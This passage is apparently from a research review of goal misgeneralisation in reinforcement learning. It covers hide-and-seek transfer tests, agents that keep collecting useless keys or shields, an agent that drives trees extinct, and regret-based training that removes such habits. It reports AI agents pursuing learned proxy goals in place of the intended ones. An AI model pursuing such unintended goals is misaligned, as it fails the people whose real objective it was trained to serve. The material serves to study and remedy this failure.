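The results are learning curves averaged over three training runs, or six for Construction From Blueprint, where the runs varied more. With so few runs, small gaps between curves are weak evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that hide-and-seek training did not drastically improve performance or learning time.

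The hide-and-seek agent did best in both tasks that require locking. This fits with its having kept a tendency to lock things, but an agent without that tendency would also need to lock boxes to complete these tasks. Four of the five tasks require the agent to grab or lock something, and in the fifth it can do neither. No task lets an agent freely collect or lock objects unrelated to its goal. Construction From Blueprint comes closest, because at least four of its eight boxes are always spare, but Baker and colleagues do not report how often agents moved or locked the spare boxes.

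### Why building a shelter was no easier

The oddest result was in Shelter Construction, where agents that had built shelters in the game learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than a network that had never built anything. OpenAI concludes that the agents had a latent skill at moving objects precisely, but that a small amount of retraining wasn't enough for them to use it in other contexts.

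The researchers' explanation is that the agents' representations of their skills were "entangled" and therefore hard to adjust. For example, a network might store "push the box into the doorway" together with "seekers are coming" and "I am inside the room", so that it cannot easily use the first without the others. The researchers also conjecture that the agents did better on three tasks because they reused features, such as ways of recognising boxes and keeping track of rooms, and that doing better on the other two would have required reusing skills. If so, a habit of locking contributed little to the agents' advantage in the locking tasks.

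Some support for this comes from a further test, in which Baker and colleagues retrained copies of the agent saved at different stages of the game. Copies from later stages did better on the tasks that involve finding boxes and remembering places, which the researchers took as a sign of better memory. Performance on the building tasks was unrelated to the stage. If experience of controlling boxes had helped, later copies should have done better on the building tasks too, since hiders moved and locked more things as the game went on. Still, neither test separates memory from locking within the locking tasks, and the feature explanation remains a conjecture.

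### Retraining and zero-shot tests measure different things

In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022), Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues trained agents on the basic versions of three Atari games and tested them on variants, such as Space Invaders with invisible invaders. They measured zero-shot performance on each variant separately from performance after fine-tuning, which was 10 million more training steps starting from the old network. Zero-shot scores were sometimes good but very uneven, while fine-tuning helped in most cases.

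A zero-shot test of the habit measures the share of episodes in which an agent grabs or locks something it doesn't need, before any retraining on the new task. The hide-and-seek curves show the agent's score as retraining proceeds. As with the XLand scores, agents with similar score curves can differ greatly in how often they grab or lock things they don't need.

Measuring h(0) in these experiments would not have helped, because before retraining, the researchers randomized the weights of the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into actions. The agent therefore began each new task with much of its earlier knowledge but without its old way of choosing actions. For Object Counting, they froze the rest of the network and trained only a small add-on that read the answer from the network's memory, so that result does not measure behaviour.

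A zero-shot version could keep the old final layer, since the tasks use the same actions as the game. But the hide-and-seek agents receive no description of their task, so an agent alone in a room of boxes would have little evidence that the game had changed. Hiders did much of their building while the seekers were frozen, and a room with no active seeker may look like another preparation phase. An agent that locked boxes there might just be preparing for seekers. A fair test would need agents trained on several games, with a signal for which one they were playing.

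### What retraining can do to a habit

A habit can speed up learning when the new task rewards it. In Lock and Return, an agent that already tends to lock boxes will find the right action sooner than one that acts at random. But the same habit can slow learning in Shelter Construction, where an agent that locks every box it finds would have to stop doing so, or learn to unlock them, before it could build much.

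A learned habit can also disappear quickly, before it has any visible effect, as Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) show in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*. They had a simulated robot arm do four jobs in order: hammer a nail, push an object, pull out a peg, and push an object around a wall. The network already knew how to do the last two. While it was learning the first two, it rarely reached the others, and the updates overwrote what it knew about them. Its learning curve ended up almost indistinguishable from that of a network trained from scratch. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the old behaviour in situations from the network's earlier training, the arm completed all four jobs 80% of the time.

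So a pretrained agent can start with a strong, relevant behaviour and still have the same learning curve as one trained from scratch. For example, an agent that had learned to lock finished structures might forget that behaviour while it was still learning where to put the first box. Wołczyk and colleagues also found that when a network relearned a lost skill, the final policy differed considerably from the original. An agent that locks boxes at the end of retraining may therefore have relearned the behaviour because the new task rewards it.

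Seeing an agent lose a habit during retraining also gives little reassurance about an agent that isn't retrained. The new reward was enough to remove the behaviour, but the agent might have shown it in every episode until then.

### What slower learning would show

The slight delay in Shelter Construction could come from a habit that the agent had to unlearn, but other experiments make it hard to infer this from the delay alone.

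Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024), in *Reset & Distill*, trained simulated robot arms on one task after another. An arm trained from scratch learned to push an object around a wall in 3 million steps, with a success rate close to 100%. An arm that had first learned to sweep an object into a hole failed to learn the pushing task at all. The same network then did much better on a third task, closing a window, so it had not lost its general ability to learn. Remedies designed for that kind of loss didn't solve the problem. Across 780 two-task experiments, the size of the effect depended on which tasks came first and second, and it was generally worse with PPO, the learning algorithm that OpenAI used for hide-and-seek.

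Earlier training can get in the way even when the two tasks are nearly the same. *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks* (2021) reports that in *Catch*, a simple game about catching a falling object, agents moved from one version to another never did better overall than agents trained from scratch, and most did significantly worse. One pairing showed a brief early gain. Hoarding cannot explain the poor results, because the game gives agents nothing to stockpile. These agents also used a different learning algorithm from the hide-and-seek agents.

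Slower learning is therefore evidence that something left over from earlier training interfered with the new task, but it doesn't identify what. In Shelter Construction, it might be a tendency to lock boxes too early or to build around oneself instead of around a cylinder, or it might be internal features that suit hide-and-seek and are hard to change. Disabling locking during retraining, for both the hide-and-seek agent and the one starting from scratch, could test the first possibility. If the delay disappeared, locking would be a likely cause. Because the gap is so small, the comparison would need many more than three runs.

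### Later work on the game and its tasks

None of the follow-up studies described here repeated the comparison between hide-and-seek, curiosity and training from scratch on all five tasks. OpenAI released the tasks, so others could still do it.

The closest follow-up is *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021), by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, including Yi Wu, one of the original hide-and-seek researchers. They made Lock and Return harder by using several agents and boxes and giving reward only when all the boxes were locked and again when all the agents had returned. The agents had no earlier hide-and-seek training and learned through a curriculum that moved gradually from easy starting positions to hard ones. Two agents with two boxes succeeded 97.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the best of four other training methods. With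 four agents and four boxes, the curriculum still reached 97.0%. Agents can evidently become very good at a locking task without already having a habit of locking. The team didn't test an agent trained on hide-and-seek, so it remains unknown how much such a habit would have helped.

*Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on the game itself, reproduced four stages of strategy in a simpler version of the arena, using half as much experience as ordinary self-play. This makes it more credible that competition reliably produces shelter building and ramp use, and reduces the experience needed to train the many agents that a proper transfer test would require.

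*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) is a looser replication. Its agents can fly, and hiders earn reward directly for blocking a door or window with an object. The hiders learned to build forts, but because they were rewarded for blocking openings, the result doesn't confirm that control of objects emerges from hiding alone. Kamal and colleagues say their hiders needed 2.3 million steps, against about 25 million in the original. The original figure counts episodes, each many steps long, so the two numbers are not comparable.

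*AgentGarten* (2026), the most recent version, replaces trial-and-error learning with a pretrained foundation model. One hider and one seeker see the arena through generated video and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, they record lessons in a "playbook" for later rounds. Hiders were building shelters with panels by round 4, and seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10. These agents already knew what ramps and walls were for, so their speed is not comparable with that of networks trained from scratch.

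The playbooks are a written record of what an agent learned, which the 2019 agents lacked. A reader could check whether a lesson is to move a panel when there is an entrance to block, or just to move panels. *AgentGarten* also ran agents in four other worlds, including one in which two dogs herd sheep into a pen. Carryover could be tested without retraining by giving a new agent the hide-and-seek playbook in a world with movable panels and nobody to hide from, and seeing whether it still used the panels.

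## Keys and shields: agents that keep collecting what they no longer need

Two experiments come much closer to the useless-key test than anything in XLand, Neural MMO or hide-and-seek. In one, agents kept collecting keys when there were too few chests to use them on, and in the other, they kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Both experiments date from 2022 or earlier and used small networks trained on a single game. They are still the clearest demonstrations that a trained agent can keep collecting something it no longer needs, though only the shield experiment tracked how many objects the agents collected.

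### The keys-and-chests experiment

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in September 2019. An agent explores a maze and automatically picks up any key it walks over. Any key opens any chest but works only once, and only opening chests earns reward. Barnett suggested training the agent where chests were plentiful and keys scarce, then testing it where keys were plentiful and chests scarce. An agent could do well in training by chasing keys, because it would usually run into a chest on the way to the next key. Barnett compared chasing keys to the human appetite for calories, which served people well when food was scarce and can harm them now that it is abundant.

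Langosco and colleagues adapted the game from Heist, one of the Procgen games. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The rules and the reward stayed the same. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) gave an early account of the results on LessWrong, about a year before the conference paper.

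The agent's network takes in the screen as an image. Its actor output chooses the next action, and its critic output estimates future reward. The network has no memory, so it responds only to the current frame. The researchers trained it for 200 million timesteps, by default on 100,000 generated levels, using PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for hide-and-seek. A training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so repeating the experiment would take little compute.

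In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys could never open anything. Langosco and colleagues describe the behaviour in each of their experiments as consistent across ten random seeds in the conference version of the paper, but say only "multiple" seeds in the latest version.

The paper does not give the number of keys collected or chests opened. The researchers write that the agent "routinely" put keys first, but without a rate it is hard to know how far this exceeds chance. An agent that visited every object in random order would finish on a chest in about a third of the test mazes, because a third of the objects are chests. The study also has no matched control, such as a maze in which stones replace the surplus keys.

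The one published measurement is a graph of average return, which was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. This is weaker evidence of needless collecting than it seems. Picking up a spare key doesn't stop the agent from opening chests, so it lowers the return only by causing delay. A large drop more likely means that the agent left chests unopened or that the test mazes had fewer chests. The paper gives the ratio of keys to chests but not the totals, so the graph alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

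### What the extra keys cost in one maze

Suppose a test maze has four keys and two chests, and each chest is worth one point. The positions here are invented, but the discount of 0.999 per step is the one Langosco and colleagues used in training. An efficient agent picks up a key at step 10, opens a chest at step 20, picks up another key at step 30 and opens the other chest at step 40. Its discounted return is:

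0.999²⁰ + 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.980 + 0.961 = 1.941

Now suppose the agent does the same up to step 30, then fetches the two spare keys and reaches the second chest only at step 80. Its return is 0.999²⁰ + 0.999⁸⁰ ≈ 1.903. The table adds a third case, in which the agent never reaches the second chest.

| Behaviour in the invented maze | Chests opened | Discounted return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only the keys it needs | 2 | 1.941 | – |
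| Takes all four keys before the last chest | 2 | 1.903 | 2% |
| Never reaches the last chest | 1 | 0.980 | 50% |

The detour doubles the agent's finishing time but lowers its return by only 2%. One unfinished run lowers the average return as much as about 25 runs with the detour.

The same arithmetic helps explain why training would not have discouraged the behaviour. In the training mazes, chests outnumbered keys, so every key could open something and the best strategy was to collect them all. An agent that put off opening chests while it looked for more keys lost a little reward to discounting, but it never encountered a useless key.

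### A later version with a better comparison

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game as a simple grid, mainly to test whether changing the training levels could remove the habit. Their ordinary training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and their test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either kind of maze, so a lower limit on openings cannot explain a lower score in the test mazes. However, some mazes are impossible to complete.

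The failure appeared again in agents that had trained almost entirely on mazes with few keys. They did well in new mazes of that kind and badly when keys were plentiful. In the mazes with plentiful keys, they also scored highly on a proxy goal that favours collecting keys. This score is the closest measure to a key count in either study.

The 2025 experiment also included agents that trained only on mazes with surplus keys, and their return indicates what the network can achieve there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use that return as a ceiling because some mazes are impossible. These agents did better than the others on the same mazes, so the others' shortfall isn't entirely due to chests being harder to find when there are only three.

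### Chasing the keys on the screen

In the game used in the 2022 paper, the keys the agent is carrying appear in the top right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures of keys instead of opening the remaining chests.

A visual error is surely part of the explanation. The network receives the whole screen as one image and has to learn that the corner is not part of the maze. Training may have given it little reason to learn this. Chests were plentiful, so the agent would seldom have carried many keys at once, and a long row of them was probably unfamiliar. The network also has no memory, so it cannot detect that it has been heading for the same corner for the last hundred steps.

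But the visual error doesn't explain why the agent was looking for keys when it already had some and there were chests left to open. An agent that headed for a chest whenever it held a key would not have gone after another key, real or not. The error affected this agent's behavior because it was still looking for keys.

These episodes are still poor examples of goal misgeneralisation, which requires the agent to remain competent. An agent stuck trying to reach a picture is neither collecting keys nor opening chests. These episodes would be better counted as capability failures, separately from those in which the agent collects every key and then finishes the maze. The distinction also matters for the return graph, because getting stuck reduces reward far more than a detour does.

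One control would be to hide the inventory or move it to another corner. If the agent then got stuck in the new corner, that would show that the pictures attracted it. If it still gathered surplus keys with the inventory hidden, the visual error would explain the stuck episodes but not the habit. Langosco and colleagues do not describe such a test.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a DeepMind paper, tests for a similar habit in a game called Monster Gridworld. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters that chase it. It gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point if it runs into a monster without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Monsters have a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn, so the agent cannot simply outrun them. It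 can carry up to ten shields but earns no points for collecting them.

The best strategy is to focus on collecting shields while monsters are present and apples once they are gone. The agent sees the whole grid, including any monsters, and how many shields it is carrying.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each training length, they trained ten networks for at least three billion steps, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. They plotted the number of shields and apples collected over an episode, and did the same for an agent that moved at random.

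The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. In a short episode, monsters are almost always present, so favouring shields throughout makes sense. In the longer test, the agents had often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, but they kept pursuing shields at the expense of apples.

The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, both groups picked up shields at roughly the same rate as the random agent. Since trained agents usually cover more ground than random ones, this suggests that neither group was still drawn to shields.

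Weaker skill could explain part of the difference in apples. The 25-step agents had spent little of their training in a world without monsters, so they may have had less practice at gathering apples efficiently. Weaker skill is a poor explanation for the extra shields, though, because the agents had to walk to them.

Training penalized the 25-step agents very little for preferring shields when there were no monsters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one training episode in 50 includes a few steps without monsters, and that the agent misses one apple in those steps because it prefers shields. It then loses an average of 0.02 points per episode. If a 200-step test includes 150 steps without monsters, and the same preference makes the agent miss one apple every 15 of those steps, it loses 10 points, which is 500 times the average loss per training episode.

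An agent with so little experience of a world without monsters also had no evidence that they would stay away, so stocking up on shields could be a sensible precaution. The agents trained on longer episodes had the chance to learn that shields were no longer useful. The result is therefore weaker evidence of poor reasoning, but the behaviour is still a habit in practice, because the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.

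The test both removed the monsters and made the episode longer than any the agents had played. Putting an agent trained on 25-step episodes in a 25-step episode without monsters would separate the two effects. If it went for shields from the start, the episode's length could not be the cause. The ten-shield limit offers another check, because without monsters an agent loses no shields and can reach the limit. If it then kept walking to shields it had no room for, it would be hard to explain this as caution.

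### A harvest the agent learned to limit

In another game from the same paper, Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down. Taking trees is the whole purpose here, so the question is whether it learns to leave some. If n trees remain out of a maximum of 10, the chance that a new one appears at each step is:

r = max[10⁻⁶, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)]

The chance is about 29% with nine trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. Chopping the last tree therefore earns one point and almost ends the supply of trees.

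Shah and colleagues never reset this world, and the agent kept learning as it played. At first it was so bad at chopping trees that every improvement brought more reward. Once it became competent, it usually cleared the whole grid and then earned almost nothing for a long time. It eventually learned to hold back, and by the end it had almost no tendency to seek out trees when six or fewer remained, but a strong one when there were seven or more.

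The agent corrected itself only because its network was still learning and the trees could still return. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, and the agent drove the trees extinct. Further learning could not help it then. The key and shield agents could not correct their habits because their networks did not change during the test.

### The case for calling these behaviours goals

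Collecting surplus keys is an acquisitive habit, whatever the explanation. If we call it a goal, we also claim that thinking of the agent as aiming for keys helps predict what it will do in new situations.

Langosco and colleagues make this case in the conference paper by adopting the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for explaining a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had aims. They describe the agent's aim as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. This description has some support, since the agent found keys in layouts it had never seen.

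Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation also provides a way to compare one possible goal with another:

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R)

Here τ is the agent's path and R is a goal. The probability of a goal given the path is proportional to how likely the path would be if the agent had that goal, times how plausible the goal was before we saw the path.

Suppose an agent carrying a key reaches five junctions, each with a key on one side and a chest on the other. An agent seeking keys would turn towards the key 90% of the time, and one seeking chests 10% of the time. If the agent turns towards the key at four of the five junctions, the evidence favours the key goal by 9⁴ ÷ 9 = 729 to 1. These numbers are invented, and Langosco and colleagues did the real calculation only for a small grid without keys.

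The result depends on which goals are on the list. An agent that always walked to the nearest object would also collect many keys in the test mazes, where two out of three objects are keys. The calculation above would wrongly classify it as a key seeker if keys were closer at most junctions. Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written programs, one that collected keys as efficiently as possible and one that did the same with chests. Adding a third program that went to the nearest object would make this a much better test.

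Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation differently, based on what a network could do with a little more training. A network is capable of a task if it can do the task well after brief tuning, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is capable of the intended goal in the new setting but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal. The researchers point out that this definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally or to have anything like a desire.

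The shield agents fit even this modest sense of the word only loosely. They kept eating apples, and they collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred shields would have. Shah and colleagues therefore describe a range of possible goals, from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them, and place the 25-step agents somewhere in the middle. One could equally describe these agents as having the right goal but being slow to notice that circumstances had changed.

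Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives reason not to assume that the network contains one definite goal. In their coin game, the coin was always beside a wall at the far right during training. The researchers then made the wall permeable. The agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The part that chose actions had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign a high value to being at the wall. For the key agent, one could check whether the critic's estimate rises when the agent picks up a key it cannot use. If it did not, "collect keys" would describe the agent's movements but not the critic's estimates of reward.

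### One game and one task

Both experiments changed the conditions within a familiar game. The key agents faced a different mix of objects, and the shield agents played for longer. Opening chests and eating apples still earned the same reward, so neither group had a new task. Because each agent learned only one game, the results cannot show whether training on many games would have strengthened or weakened the habit.

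Unlike the XLand agents, the key and shield agents received no task description that could have indicated that they should stop collecting. The key agent saw only the picture of the maze, and its training had given it no reason to ignore a key based on the number of chests. These results therefore don't show that an XLand agent would also keep collecting items it no longer needs.

However, an agent given the relevant information may still not use it. Shah and colleagues also tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing points, even though its inputs included its past rewards. Training had rarely, if ever, given it a reason not to follow its partner.

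The DeepMind researchers designed many of their paper's examples to produce the failure, and they note that such examples provide little information about how likely it is in practice. The same caution applies to the keys, since Barnett chose the proportions so that chasing keys would work in training and fail in the test.

A version of the game with a task description would connect these results to XLand. Researchers could train one agent on several tasks in the same mazes, such as opening chests, reaching an exit and finding a coloured tile, and tell it each time which task it had. Some training mazes for tasks other than opening chests would need to contain keys, so that the agent could learn when to leave them. The test would be a new task in a maze with many keys and no chests. Arghal and colleagues have since tried something similar with a language model, which received its task in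 words and still picked up a useless key in some runs.

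## How much varied training removes the habit

The key agents of 2022 never saw a surplus key in training, and the agents that collected the most shields had seldom seen a world without monsters. One remedy is to include such situations in training, which seems to have worked for the shield agents trained on longer episodes. In experiments with coins, cheese and keys, the amount of this training an agent needed depended on how often the corrective levels appeared and how much reward the agent lost in them by following the habit.

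### Moving a few of the coins

In CoinRun, a Procgen game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. In test levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They then trained a series of agents with the coin at a random position in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels (2,000 of the study's default 100,000) made the agents much less likely to run past the coin, and larger shares helped more.

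An agent can reach the coin without aiming for it. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same problem, reports that an agent trained only with the coin on the right still got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, presumably because the coin often lay on its route. Langosco and colleagues account for such accidental successes with an estimate for an agent that cannot see the coin.

Their maze experiment was less encouraging. A mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, enlarging the region in steps from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but agents still used the corner as a guide unless their training region was quite large.

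The difference probably comes from how much an agent loses by pursuing the false goal. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin usually loses the whole reward. A mouse that heads for the corner when the cheese is two squares from it is still going roughly the right way, and loses only a few steps.

### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, an agent earns the same reward whether it runs right or seeks the coin. Training on another 100,000 such levels makes the agent better at avoiding enemies, but doesn't favor one goal over the other. Procgen's designers built it to produce varied levels, but Langosco and colleagues conclude that keeping an agent from learning the wrong goal takes "diversity of a different sort".

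When two goals fit the training equally well, the one an agent pursues afterwards can depend on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a green line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Many preferred the green line and others the yellow gem.

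This is probably because a screen makes yellow from red and green light. An agent that had learned to follow the green signal would go to the green line, and one that had learned to follow the red signal would go to the gem. More mazes with yellow lines would not have determined which signal an agent learned, because both would have led to the same square every time.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain mathematically why a few levels of the right kind can help. A level is separating if an agent can pursue the false goal perfectly there and still fall short on the true one. If returns range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are separating, an agent that always pursues the false goal has an average loss of at most α, because it loses at most 1 on each separating level and nothing on the others. In practice, training finds a policy within some margin ε of the best, so the false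 goal can survive if α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that survival is possible, because it does not model which goals are easy for a network to learn.

A habit of collecting keys is harder to remove than a habit of running past coins, because it lowers the average return less. With 2% of the coins moved, ignoring the coin lowers an agent's average return by up to 2%. In the invented maze with four keys and two chests, fetching the spare keys lowered the return by about 2%. If one training maze in ten were like this, the habit would lower the average return by only 0.2%.

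### Choosing levels by regret

One way to find rare but informative levels is to look for those where the agent falls furthest short of what it could have achieved. This shortfall is called regret. For a policy π on a level θ, it is:

Regret(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

Regret is the best possible return on the level, V*, minus the agent's own expected return, V. In the invented maze, the best possible return is 1.941. The agent that fetched the spare keys before the last chest has a regret of 0.038, and the agent that never reached the last chest has a regret of 0.961.

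Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose worst regret is as small as possible:

min over π of max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes this as a game between two players, one that adjusts the agent and one that chooses the levels where the agent has the most regret.

This should work against a false goal even when separating levels are very rare. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is highest on levels where the cheese is far from the corner, so training concentrates on those levels until the behaviour changes. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret on every level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of that ideal, the agent's regret is at most ε on any mix of levels, however rare those levels were at first.

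The guarantee only limits how much reward the agent can lose to a habit, so a habit that reduces reward by less than ε can survive. A short detour for a useless key may reduce it very little.

Regret also works better than difficulty for choosing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried selecting the levels where the agent earned least. In most runs on the cheese mazes, about 80% of the selected levels were impossible, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents learned little from the selected levels. An impossible level has zero regret, because even the best policy earns nothing there.

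### What happened in practice

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of supplying levels:

- Domain randomisation draws new levels from a fixed mix.
- Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels, estimates the agent's regret on them, and trains mainly on those with the highest estimates.
- ACCEL does the same but also edits the stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main experiments, its edits could copy a separating level with small changes but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

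They tested these methods in three grid games, training agents with no separating levels, with only separating levels, and with shares ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The table shows the approximate share of separating levels that domain randomisation needed before the false goal stopped being a problem.

| Game | False goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | 10% |
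| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | 10% |

The threshold also depends on how easily the network can learn the false goal, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun doesn't apply generally. In the dish game, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's. With a single copy of each, even domain randomisation worked fairly well with small shares.

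Longer training helped domain randomisation a little. When 0.1% of the levels in the dish game were separating levels, it gradually overcame the false goal after 200 million steps. With smaller shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Choosing levels by regret usually did better. In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were separating, and some worked with fewer. ACCEL with an exact calculation of the best possible return was the most successful combination. It was highly resistant to the false goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was separating.

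#### Keys and chests

In keys and chests, the separating mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers scored the false goal by the average number of keys the agent carried during an episode. An agent that collects its three necessary keys early also scores higher, so the score is not a count of useless pickups.

The exact calculation worked well here, but it required a program to solve every maze. The program compared 21,600 orders for collecting three keys and opening three chests, using the shortest path between each pair of objects. Such a comparison is feasible on a 13-by-13 grid with a known goal, but not in most complex worlds.

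Without such a program, the researchers estimated the best possible return on each level from the highest return the agent had achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation and selected separating mazes no more often than chance would. High returns were hard to reach by luck in mazes with few chests, so the estimates were probably too low.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible return in a maze is 2.9. The agent averages 1.9 because it spends too long collecting keys, and its best attempt so far had a return of 2.0. Its true regret is the best possible return minus its average, or 1.0. The estimate uses its best attempt instead, which gives only 0.1, so training is likely to skip the maze. The more consistently the agent collects useless keys, the less likely it is to get the high return that would reveal the problem.

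Agents trained only on mazes with surplus keys also did poorly in the kind of maze they had never seen, with few keys and many chests. An agent has to see both kinds of maze to learn when extra keys are worth collecting.

### When regret-based training fails

Poor regret estimates are a problem well beyond this game. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) calls them a "fundamental challenge" because they can shift training towards levels where the agent does badly through randomness and away from levels it would learn from.

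Some researchers instead choose levels by learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) takes this approach. Learnability could be worse than regret at removing a harmless habit. If an agent fetches a useless key but still always reaches the exit, it counts as having mastered the level, so learnability would not favour training on that level again. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for false goals.

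Regret-based training also needs access to separating levels. In the main experiments, every method stopped working when these levels were rare enough, except ACCEL with the exact calculation, which worked at every share above zero. At zero, the methods had no separating levels to select. In a further experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits change the number of keys and chests or move the cheese, and ACCEL filled its store with separating levels even when it started with none. But the researchers had chosen the edits, so ACCEL did not have to identify the ratio of keys to chests as important.

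The guarantee is weaker when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose half the mazes have a locked door out of sight, and the agent cannot tell which half it is in. Fetching the key wastes time in the mazes without a door, but without the key the agent gets stuck in the others. No policy can remove all of this regret, so training may keep returning to these mazes and leave a smaller, avoidable mistake elsewhere uncorrected. This matters for XLand, where agents see the world in first person.

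The method also relies on the reward being correct in the unusual levels it selects. If the designers scored those levels incorrectly, selecting them more often would reinforce the mistake.

### Training on one goal and then another

Training can be varied by changing the mix of levels or by changing the goal partway through. Brown and Young studied the second method in 8-by-8 mazes. An agent earned 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible objects. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others did the same and then trained on a second object for another 3 million. These two groups together had 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained in mazes that also contained an object worth no points, bringing the total to 298.

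The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. For each agent, they scored every object using three-quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This shows that the agents' preferences were fairly stable, but not that anyone could have predicted them from the training.

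An agent's first goal still affected its preferences after it was trained on a second. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the goal object's value until it reaches a fixed target, and then stops. In a simplified version with a target of 1 and equal learning for every feature, the values would be:

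| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

At the start of the second stage, the red cross already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 is left to learn, and the model splits it between red and cross. Nothing reduces the value of diamonds, so this agent would choose a blue diamond over a blue cross even though crosses were its most recent goal.

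In the full model, some features can also be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. The model has 57 fitted parameters, which all the agents share.

| Correctly predicted preferences | Full model | Using only the last goal |
|---|---|---|
| Counting episodes that reached neither object | 87.71% | 77.28% |
| Leaving those episodes out | 79.03% | 71.69% |

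These figures exclude near-ties and come from a model fitted to all the agents, so they are not a pure test of prediction. But the model's average error was only slightly larger for agents left out of the fitting. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted agents with two stages much better than chance. A version that ignored the order of the two goals scored 87.10% on the measure in the first row, almost as high as the full model, which suggests that order mattered much less than what an agent had trained on.

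Each agent had only one random seed, and all used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results are a reason to be cautious about any single agent, but patterns across hundreds of agents are less likely to be due to chance.

The persistence of old goals also fits the earlier results on separating levels. Agents that trained on the red cross with no other object present never had the chance to go to a blue diamond by mistake, so no level in their training discouraged it.

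### What this predicts for agents trained on very many tasks

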